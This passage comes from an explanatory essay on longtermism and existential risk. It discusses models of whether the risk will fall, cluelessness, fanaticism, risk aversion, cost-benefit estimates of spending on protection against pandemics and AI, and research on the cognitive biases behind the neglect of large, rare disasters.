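- Removing a fixed number of percentage points, rather than a fraction of the risk, gains fv/r. This makes high risk a disadvantage. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% and only 0.005v when it is 20%.
- If each century is better than the last, prevention is worth more. When the value of a century grows with the square of time, a 10% relative cut is worth about 50,000v at a risk of 0.2%, but only 4.5v at a risk of 20%.
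- An action might reduce the risk in every future century by 10%. At a starting risk of 20%, that is worth about 0.56v.

So a person who combines a high estimate of the risk with an enormous estimate of the future also needs a reason to think that the danger will pass.

### Whether the danger will pass

The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk is one in six this century and 0.01% in every later century, and each century humanity survives has value v, then surviving this century gives access to a future with an expected value of 9,999v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 1/60, which adds (1 + 9,999)v/60, or about 167v. The same cut adds 0.1v if the risk stays at one in six.

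The next table shows what Thorstad's formula gives for a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming a risk of one in six per century throughout the dangerous period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 0.01% a century | Later risk of 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 167v | 1.7v |
| 10 centuries | 32v | 0.4v |
| 20 centuries | 5.3v | 0.15v |
| 50 centuries | 0.12v | 0.1v |

The gain is large only if the danger ends soon and the risk then becomes very low. Thorstad compares two people. One has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend, but a long life ahead if they survive. The other faces the same daily risk all year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and should probably enjoy the time they have.

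The result of Tarsney's model depends mainly on much the same thing. If the risk is 0.01% a century, or about one in a million a year, his space-settlement scenario strongly favours the pandemic research. If the risk is one in six a century, or about 1 in 550 a year, the health programmes are the better choice even with space settlement.

The astronomer Carl Sagan and, more recently, Ord have suggested that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that the risk will fall once wisdom catches up. Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would reduce the risk nearly enough. For example, if a country with 5% of the world's population came to care equally about everyone on Earth, preventing extinction would become at most 20 times as important to it.

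The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise argument. In his model, consumption increases existential risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but doubts that consumption creates the largest risks. He considers new technology a more likely source, and argues that safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it.

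Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety. Many longtermists believe that societies spend far too little, for deep-rooted reasons. The more firmly they believe this, the less they can rely on his model to predict that the danger will pass.

Space settlement might also make humanity safer. Tarsney accepts that it would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but thinks it would do much less against engineered pathogens, nuclear war or hostile AI. He adds that people could hardly have imagined most of today's worst risks a century ago, so future technology may bring new ones.

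None of this shows that the risk will stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. Humanity could survive that long only if the risk were very low for nearly all of that time. So someone who thinks the risk is high now, but that humanity has a real chance of lasting a billion years, must think there is a real chance that the risk will fall. A 10% chance of the most favourable case in the table is still worth about 17v, but a 1% chance is worth less than 2v. Thorstad's model doesn't refute longtermism, but it shows that the case for longtermism depends heavily on the prediction that the risk will fall, for which there is little evidence.

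### Cluelessness

Both models count only an action's effect on whether humanity survives, but every action has countless other effects. The philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Hitler. If consequences over thousands of years decide whether an act was right, the bandit could not have known whether he should spare her.

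In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves argues that cases like this are less troubling than they look. The bandit had no more reason to expect the woman's descendants to include a tyrant than to include someone who would stop one. The unknown effects are equally likely to be good or bad, so they cancel out, and he can decide based on what he can foresee.

But sometimes there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets save children's lives. That may increase the population, or it may lead parents to have fewer children because they expect more of them to survive. Either change could help or harm the economy, the environment and political stability for generations. These reasons are different in kind, so we can't assume that they cancel. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Efforts to prevent extinction also face it, since research on dangerous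 pathogens may help people make both vaccines and weapons.

One response is to make a best estimate and act on it, as Tarsney's model does by assuming that a rational person can give every possibility a precise probability. Other philosophers think that such precise numbers are made up, and that our evidence often supports only a range of probabilities. If bed nets are the better choice at one end of the range and the worse choice at the other, perhaps we may reasonably choose either way. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that this permissive rule has awkward results, since it may not even allow us to say that giving to a malaria charity is better than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children.

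Longtermists can reply that ordinary charity has unpredictable long-run effects too. Greaves has suggested that this unpredictability may even favour longtermism, since we might do better to look for actions whose long-run effects are easier to judge than those of bed nets. This is a good answer to someone who thinks near-term charity avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that neglecting the future is a mistake. If we can't rank the options, someone who ignores the far future hasn't chosen a worse one.

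We may also be clueless about whether the future will be good. In the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), Kruus accepts for the sake of argument that human life has been improving and that people have become more moral, but doubts that we can project these trends over thousands or millions of years. He uses Karl Popper's argument that history depends on future discoveries, which nobody can predict because anyone who could predict a discovery would already have made it.

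If we have no idea at all whether the future will be good or bad, the two possibilities balance and preventing extinction has no expected long-run benefit. It would still save people alive today, but Kruus finds that in that case some global health charities would do more good for the money. Milder uncertainty would reduce the long-run benefit but not eliminate it.

The chances of good and bad outcomes have to balance almost exactly for this to work. Take a future of 10¹⁴ lives that has a 50.1% chance of being good and a 49.9% chance of being equally bad. Its expected value is still that of 200 billion good lives, about 25 times the number of people alive now. People generally try to make their lives better rather than worse, which is some reason to think a good future is more likely. But it is hard to explain how anyone could tell a 50.1% chance from a 49.9% chance a million years ahead.

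### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

Expected-value reasoning implies that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than any ordinary benefit that is certain. Philosophers call this fanaticism. It resembles Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Many people would refuse to let thousands of children die for a 2-in-10²⁰ chance of a benefit, however great.

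This objection applies more strongly to a single donor than to humanity. Tarsney's p is small because $1 million is a small share of the world's resources. He assumes that an all-out effort by humanity would raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point, and few people would call a government fanatical for preparing against a 1% risk. Even so, the reason to prefer such an effort to other large projects may depend on the small chance that the future is enormous.

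The obvious solution, ignoring any chance below some threshold such as one in a billion, can lead someone to ignore a serious risk. If a million independent dangers each have a one in two billion chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 1 in 2,000. Someone who applied the threshold to each danger separately would ignore them all.

Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a deeper problem in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2020). In their example, you hold a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. You can exchange it, as many times as you like, for a ticket that offers ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to pay out. Each exchange looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 exchanges you have traded a guaranteed year for less than a one in 10²¹ chance of an unimaginably long life.

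If you accept every exchange, you are a fanatic, but if you refuse any of them, you turn down a vastly better prize to avoid a trivial extra risk. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which gives up one of the most basic principles of rational choice.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) adds that anyone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes make a judgement they know they would reverse if they learned more, and concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism. Tarsney has developed a compromise that lets people sometimes ignore tiny probabilities, but less often the more uncertain they are about how much value exists elsewhere in the world. He thinks the compromise probably still requires the foundation to fund the pandemic research, but considers the case borderline.

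Every position here has a serious drawback. A person who won't base a decision on a chance of 2 in 10²⁰ may be wrong, but they aren't making a simple error that training could correct.

### Risk aversion

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects to expected value for a different reason. Most people think it is reasonable to prefer a certain 30 units of something good to a 50% chance of 100 units, even when each unit is worth the same. In a theory developed by Lara Buchak, a cautious person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, for example, the gamble is worth 0.5² × 100, or 25 units, which is less than the certain 30.

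This can reverse the case for preventing extinction, because a surviving humanity might have a long and miserable future. Pettigrew assumes that such a future is a hundred times less likely than a long and happy one. For example, the happy future might have a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the miserable one 1 in 100,000, with extinction as the only other outcome. If the happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad, expected value favours survival by 100 to 1. But when we square the probabilities, the happy future has a weight of one in a million and the miserable one about 20 in a million, so extinction is better than taking the chance.

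Pettigrew concludes that a sufficiently risk-averse person who cares only about the total balance of human happiness and suffering should give money to hasten extinction rather than prevent it. He also argues that people who aren't risk-averse should do the same, because morality requires them to respect the caution of those they affect, just as the leader of a nervous climbing party should turn back.

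A utilitarian can reply that other people's attitudes to risk matter only if ignoring them makes someone worse off. Critics also say the conclusion discredits the theory, whose main attraction is that it fits how ordinary people think about risk. Ordinary people would be horrified at destroying the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of a terrible future. Pettigrew answers that maximizing expected value has shocking results too, since it can require us to let a million people die to raise the chance of a billion-year future by 1 in 10¹⁴.

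His result also depends heavily on the assumption that a long, happy future is unlikely. If the chance of a happy future were 90% and the chance of a miserable one were 0.9%, still a hundred times smaller, the same squaring would give them weights of 81% and about 1.8%. Even this cautious person would then want humanity to survive.

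## How far spending on protection falls short

People who think humanity neglects existential risk often point out that it spends more on ice cream than on reducing that risk. Ord made this comparison in *The Precipice*, where he also wrote that the body supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, has a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

### What the comparisons count

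The ice cream figure is a market research firm's estimate of worldwide sales in 2018, about $60 billion. Spending on existential risk is much harder to count. Ord put the amount aimed specifically at reducing it at about $100 million a year in 2020, which would make the ice cream market 600 times as large. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, think this greatly understates what society gives up for safety, because it omits what people forgo due to regulation and many efforts that guard against small disasters as well as large ones.

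The Biden administration's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, or $17.6 billion a year. That annual amount was 176 times Ord's figure for the whole world, though a request is not the same as money spent. *Longtermism*, an introduction by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, repeats the ice cream claim but adds the necessary qualification "at least by some measures".

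The McDonald's comparison is sounder but narrower. The treaty body's budget in 2019 was $1.4 million, half of the roughly $2.8 million a year it cost to run an average McDonald's. But that budget leaves out what governments spend on their own biological defences.

Ord wrote that the world was spending billions of dollars on making AI systems more capable and only tens of millions on making them safe. The US National Science Foundation later offered $20 million in grants for AI safety research. All these figures date from 2018 to 2023, and current ones may be quite different.

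To show neglect, one has to estimate how far extra money would reduce the danger and what that reduction is worth. Even exact, current spending totals would not be enough, because low spending isn't neglect if more money would achieve nothing. Ord, for example, wants to raise the treaty body's budget to $80 million a year. Shulman and Thornley also want member states to let it investigate suspected breaches, and without that power a bigger staff might not achieve much.

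### What a small cut in risk is worth

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It isn't the price of a particular person's life, and hardly anyone would accept that sum in exchange for certain death.

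Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European ones on surveys. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

About 340 million people live in the United States. Cutting the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 of them in expectation. At $10 million per life, that is worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per person, without counting any benefit to future generations.

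This method has limits. Researchers measure the value of a statistical life from small risks, and it can't be scaled up indefinitely. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 10% chance of death would be worth $1 million to each person, more than most people have. People may also value avoiding a shared death differently from avoiding a solitary one. A parent might pay more to prevent a disaster that would also kill her children.

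Estimating the probabilities is a bigger problem. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture on how economists should treat the subject, points out that long records give the yearly chance of a house fire, about 1 in 300, but no such record exists for extinction.

Even without a firm probability, we can ask how effective spending would have to be to be worthwhile. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 1% of it a year for ten years costs $8,500 per person. If we value a life at $10 million, that is worth paying when it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,200. The table shows how demanding this requirement is at different levels of risk, ignoring growth and discounting.

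| Chance of everyone dying in the next ten years | Share of that risk the spending must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85% |
| 0.5% | 17% |
| 1% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.85% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 5% needs only modest confidence that money would help, while someone who thinks it is 0.1% would need to believe that the money could remove nearly all of the risk.

### How much protection is worth buying

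Shulman and Thornley apply the method to their $400 billion package with a lower value of life and heavy discounting. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17% chance of a global catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion people, the average American has about a 1% chance of being killed by one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

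Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, and discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to the paper's figure of $646 billion. If each life is valued at $11.8 million, the discount rate is 3%, and the risk falls by 0.5 points, which is the paper's preferred estimate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

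That preferred estimate is ambitious. A 0.5-point cut would remove more than a quarter of the total risk they expect over the decade, while a 0.1-point cut would remove about 5%. If the real risk were only a fifth as high, even the smaller cut would remove more than a quarter of it.

Shulman and Thornley also apply a standard from health economics, $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year. By that standard, a 0.1-point cut in risk is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. Some analysts still use an older threshold of $50,000. At that threshold the package as a whole would not be worth its cost, though they think many of the individual measures would be.

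The case for the pandemic measures is stronger. They account for about $300 billion of the cost, or $30 billion a year. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. If the measures cut the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8%, they would be worth $32 billion a year, even if they did nothing to prevent anything worse.

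Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much to spend on AI alone. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He grants that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. In his model, people choose how much income to give up over a period of about ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. If they spend a total of n years' GDP, the risk is

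δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)ⁿ]

Here δ₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In his baseline, he sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. He values the life that an average American would have left in ten years' time at about 120 years' income.

Jones concludes that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in about a third.

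These results are hard to reconcile with the value of life he uses. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income. If a life is worth 120 years' income, lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only 0.4 years' income. The other cases have the same problem.

| Assumptions | Jones's best share of GDP each year | Total cost, in years' income | Value of the risk removed, in years' income |
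|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 2.32 | 0.96 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 2.08 | 0.73 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 1.25 | 0.52 |

The equations in this March 2025 draft appear to include ten years of spending in the reduction in risk but only one year in the cost. With the full cost included, the best choice at the baseline is to spend nothing, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending 15.8% a year would be right if the initial risk were 10%. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, but those answers weren't about the next ten years.

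His more modest conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, could still be right. It depends on how much the spending lowers the risk, and his baseline is very pessimistic. On his formula, $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same sum, spread over three kinds of catastrophe, would lower it by at least 20 times as much. Neither assumption comes from measurement, and the difference between them matters more than whether a life is valued at $7 million or $12 million.

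Jones has since held to this view, saying in an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a separate model. Under some of their assumptions, people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

### When the risk itself is uncertain

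The size of the risk can be even harder to estimate than the effect of spending. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) use three methods to estimate the chance that engineered diseases will cause human extinction.

- They take a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, whose median estimate was a 2% chance by 2100.
- They take a published risk assessment of American research on potential pandemic pathogens and scale it up to cover deliberate misuse and research in other countries. This gives a yearly chance of a pandemic between 0.016% and 0.8%. They then assume that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary.
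- They extend the pattern of deaths in past attacks and wars. An attack with biological or chemical weapons that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. They project this out to attacks that kill five billion people, and assume that one in ten of those would lead to extinction. They do the same for wars.

The next table converts each estimate to a yearly risk and shows what removing it for one year would be worth to 340 million Americans at $10 million a life.

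| Basis of the estimate | Yearly chance | Value of removing it for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 in 4,600 | $740 billion |
| Pathogen research, high estimate | 1 in 1.25 million | $2.7 billion |
| Pathogen research, low estimate | 1 in 63 million | $54 million |
| Pattern of past terrorism | 1 in 710,000 | $4.8 billion |
| Pattern of past wars | 1 in 2 million | $1.7 billion |

The highest estimate is about 14,000 times the lowest. If the survey is right, the danger of extinction alone could justify an enormous programme, but under any of the other estimates it would not justify spending $30 billion a year. The lower figures may be too low, since they are based on past experience and leave out the possibility that biotechnology will make such weapons much easier to build. But the survey was informal, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie think its answers are probably highly subjective and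 unreliable.

They conclude that reducing extinction risk can be more cost-effective than ordinary biosecurity even on their conservative estimates, especially if future generations count. If only the present generation counts, ordinary pandemics matter more. The risk assessment they use suggests that an escaped flu virus could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Multiplied by their yearly chances of a pandemic, that gives between 640 and 640,000 expected deaths a year, compared with about 130 to 6,400 from extinction on the same estimates. So for the present generation, the main reason to make laboratories safer is to prevent pandemics that humanity would survive.

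### Whether richer societies will close the gap

The shortfall might shrink without any change in how people reason, simply because they get richer. In the main model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, which develops Aschenbrenner's earlier work, the level of technology, A, sets the most that a society could consume. A planner lets people consume a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to

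A^α × x^β

In the model, better technology makes the world more dangerous, and giving up consumption makes it safer. The second effect is assumed to be stronger than the first (β > α), so a society could reduce the risk by holding its consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety.

As in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, safety becomes more worth buying as wealth grows, so the risk can rise at first and then fall. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if extra consumption loses value quickly enough as wealth grows, which means that η in the Ramsey formula must be greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from the economics literature.

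In their illustration, the risk of a man-made existential catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today, rises until about 2049 and then falls, leaving humanity about a 65% chance of never suffering one. The planner gives up nothing for safety before 2049. They admit this is unappealing and say that adjusting the model could fix it. By their formulas, the planner would be giving up at least 70% of potential consumption a century after 2049.

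The model also implies that halting growth would be dangerous, since it would leave humanity permanently exposed to existing risks. In the paper's illustration, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write more cautiously that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

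But like the earlier model, this one assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, so it can't show that a shortfall will close. The right amount rises with wealth, so if a government always spent a tenth of the right amount, both its spending and the shortfall would grow every decade.

Real governments also have rivals, and each can leave the others to pay for protection. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early version of the model, a commenter argues that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich they become.

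History offers some support for both sides. The Australian Treasury lecture credits better detection by astronomers and seismologists with reducing the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes in recent decades, and richer societies can more easily pay for such work. Rich countries could also have afforded enough protective equipment and testing capacity for a major pandemic, but the lecture points out that many still lacked them when Covid-19 arrived, despite the warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika.

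## How people judge vast numbers and disasters that have never happened

Many rich countries may have been unprepared for Covid-19 partly because people are bad at judging dangers that are very large, very rare or entirely new. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) was the first systematic attempt to explain the neglect of existential risk in this way. It relies on decades of research into heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to judge things quickly, and biases, the predictable errors those shortcuts cause.

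Yudkowsky covers about ten errors. Some, such as looking only for evidence that supports what one already believes, could make a risk seem larger or smaller than it is. The errors most likely to leave people underprotected affect how they judge large numbers of victims, events outside anyone's memory and very small probabilities, and how they react when nobody else seems worried. None of the experiments he describes was about human extinction, because psychologists had not yet run any.

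### Scope neglect

Scope neglect is the tendency to value a benefit almost the same no matter how many it helps. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues report the best-known example in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). They asked shoppers at two malls in Georgia how much their households would pay, through higher prices, to put nets over ponds of waste oil where migrating birds were dying. Some shoppers read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. On average, the first group offered 4 cents per bird and the last group less than a twentieth of a cent.

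Answers varied a lot within each group, so the survey could have missed a small increase. But a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that people would have paid at most about $40 more to save a hundred times as many birds. The researchers discarded 29% of the 1,205 responses, mostly because people gave no number, objected to the question or offered an implausibly large sum. Other rules for discarding responses made no important difference.

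Yudkowsky cites similar results for other goods, including human lives.

| What people were paying for | Increase in the amount of good done | Increase in what they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Saving birds from oil ponds | 100 times | 1.1 times |
| Protecting wilderness areas in four US states | 57 times | 1.3 times |
| Removing a deadly risk from drinking water | about 600 times | 4 times |

Psychologists disagree about the cause. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues think that the question brings to mind a picture, perhaps of one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and that people pay according to how the picture makes them feel. The number of birds adds little to that feeling. Another theory is that people are buying moral satisfaction and pay only enough to feel good about themselves. If so, someone who already gives to a local hospice may feel no need to do anything about existential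 risk. A third theory is that people have a rough sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it in answer to any environmental question.

Yudkowsky says that when studies do find that people respond to numbers, concern seems to grow with the logarithm of the number of victims, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. If this held for catastrophes of every size, eight billion deaths would seem only about 40% worse than eight million. If extinction also prevented the 10¹⁴ future lives of the earlier worked example, it would seem only another 40% worse, even though the number of lives lost would be 12,500 times as large. Parfit's step from a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everyone would seem to make almost no difference. These figures extend the pattern far beyond anything psychologists have tested, but they show how much of the argument for longtermism people would miss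 if they judged this way.

Economists have argued for decades about what such surveys measure. Exxon paid for the bird study. After its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the company expected officials to calculate what it owed using contingent valuation, which means asking people what they would pay for something that nobody sells. Exxon would have benefited from a finding that the answers were unreliable. The researchers deny that Exxon influenced their work, and Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test. The result helped persuade an official panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow that such surveys should have to show that answers rise with the size of the harm.

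According to the critics, the shoppers had no settled view of what the birds were worth and made up a number. Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993) point out in *Contingent valuation* that even 200,000 birds were less than 2% of the population, and that people struggle to value such small changes. A shopper who cared about the species rather than each bird might also sensibly give the same answer to all three versions, but that defence doesn't work for human lives if each one matters.

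The format of the survey matters too. Each shopper saw only one number and couldn't compare options, as a buyer in a shop can. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, wrote in the 2010 edition that surveys showing people several options side by side have found more sensitivity to scale. Scope neglect looks real, but is probably strongest when people consider one problem on its own, which is how they usually hear about a threat in the news.

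The drinking water result also complicates the cost-benefit calculations in the previous section. People would pay $3.78 to remove a risk of 0.004 deaths per 1,000 people a year, and $15.23 to remove a risk of 2.43 deaths. If the payments were also yearly, they valued a life at $945,000 in the first case and about $6,300 in the second. An agency that took the value of a life from this survey would get very different figures depending on the size of the risk it chose.

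### Numbing and identified victims

Some psychologists make the stronger claim that concern for each victim shrinks as the total grows. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, call this psychophysical numbing and compare it to the way our senses work. A candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and almost none in a bright one. In two of their studies, people thought saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer lives were at risk overall. In a third, people said a treatment would have to save more lives to deserve the same funding if the disease had more potential victims.

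In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic applied the idea to genocide. He argued that statistics of mass murder don't produce the feelings that would make people act, and concluded that we cannot rely on those feelings and need moral argument and better laws and institutions instead. Quist, in *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, extends this to human extinction. Drawing on a book by the journalist Bryan Walsh, he writes that empathy falls as the possible death toll rises, and that people feel even less for victims who have not been born.

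People may also care more about a particular person than about a statistic. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, found that people in a laboratory were more willing to compensate others who had lost money if the losers had already been chosen than if they were about to be, even though nobody learned anything about the losers in either case. *The identified victim effect* (2005), by Kogut and Ritov, reports that people would give more for a sick child when they knew who the child was, but that identifying every child in a group made essentially no difference. If these results are right, future generations are at a disadvantage, because they are a very large group of people whom nobody can identify.

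But larger studies have cast doubt on much of this research. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to repeat two of the numbing studies, with questions such as whether it is better to save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 or out of 250,000. According to FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, three attempts to repeat the first study found the opposite effect. The atlas classes the overall result as mixed.

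The evidence that people prefer to help identified victims has held up less well. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, treated this preference as established and tested whether teaching people about it would change how they gave. Maier and colleagues repeated part of this work in 2024 and found no sign of the preference. Their result, reported in FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, implies that identifying the victim explained at most about 0.3% of the variation in giving. Lee and Feeley had pooled 41 earlier results in 2016 and found a very weak effect, but Maier and colleagues' reanalysis put it close to zero after allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive findings.

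Kogut and Ritov found their pattern among a little over a hundred Israeli students, but it did not appear when the experiment was later repeated with 1,835 Americans. The Americans imagined that they had just earned $5 and could give some of it to save one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures. They offered about $3 on average, and neither the number of children nor the names and pictures made a clear difference. They offered somewhat less when the children were Russian.

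So there is little reason to believe that sympathy falls as the number of victims rises. It may still fail to rise, since the Americans offered no more for eight children than for one. That result fits scope neglect, although many people offered the full $5 allowed, so the limit may have hidden some of the difference. Dickert et al. (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, attribute scope neglect to a sudden collapse of compassion when the number of victims is large. The replications suggest that this explanation is wrong, although scope neglect itself is probably real.

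### Disasters nobody remembers

The availability heuristic means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought murder was more common than death from diabetes or stomach cancer. A follow-up study compared these errors with the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people overestimated the kinds of death the papers reported more often, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

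Nobody can remember an example of human extinction. Someone who has lived in a town for fifty years without seeing a flood has learned something about the risk, because she would probably remember one. But if humanity had died out, nobody would be left to remember it, so people will recall no extinctions whether the risk has been high or low. Even a near miss can be forgotten. The eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 75,000 years ago may have left only a few thousand people alive, but it happened long before anyone could write about it.

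Most of the practical evidence comes from floods. Yudkowsky notes that people refuse flood insurance even when heavy government subsidies make it cost much less than the expected damage. The geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that people on flood plains are "prisoners of their experience" who treat the worst recent flood as the worst that could happen. Some people may instead refuse insurance because they are short of cash, or because they expect the government to help them after a flood whether or not they are insured.

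Protection against small disasters can make large ones worse. Suppose a town floods every ten years and each flood does $10 million of damage, for an average of $1 million a year. The town builds a levee that stops everything except a once-a-century flood. Because the land now seems safe, people build more houses there, and when the great flood comes it does $200 million of damage. The average has doubled to $2 million a year. Burton and colleagues reported in 1978 that real dams and levees have this effect, making floods rarer but increasing the total damage.

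If people reason about pandemics as they do about floods, experience of SARS or swine flu might reassure rather than alarm them. People can also draw too narrow a lesson from disasters that do prompt action. After September 11, American regulators banned box-cutters from aircraft. Both before and after Hurricane Katrina, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the government was guarding particular targets against film-like plots and taking money from emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

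The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls societies' neglect of the rarest and worst disasters the tragedy of the uncommons, and he thinks a central cause is the lack of memorable examples. The idea is plausible, and the newspaper study is good evidence for the mechanism behind it. But that study covered familiar causes of death, and it showed that people overestimate rare ones as well as underestimating common ones.

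### Small probabilities

People can spend too much on protection against vivid but unlikely dangers and too little on protection against more general ones. In one study, American business students about to travel to Thailand said they would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights, and $7.44 for the whole trip. The last policy included everything in the other two, but a flight is easier to picture than a trip.

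Extinction could happen in several different ways, and psychologists have found that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 52%. Someone who considers the dangers one at a time and decides that each probably won't happen may never notice that the combined chance is more than half.

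People are also too confident when they call something nearly impossible. In another experiment, participants said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were wrong 10% of the time. Experts can be overconfident too. When doctors estimated that patients with a cough had about an 88% chance of pneumonia, fewer than 20% of those patients had it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients.

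Much of an existential risk may lie in the chance that a reassuring expert is mistaken. Suppose a physicist puts the risk from an experiment at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that her theory is wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

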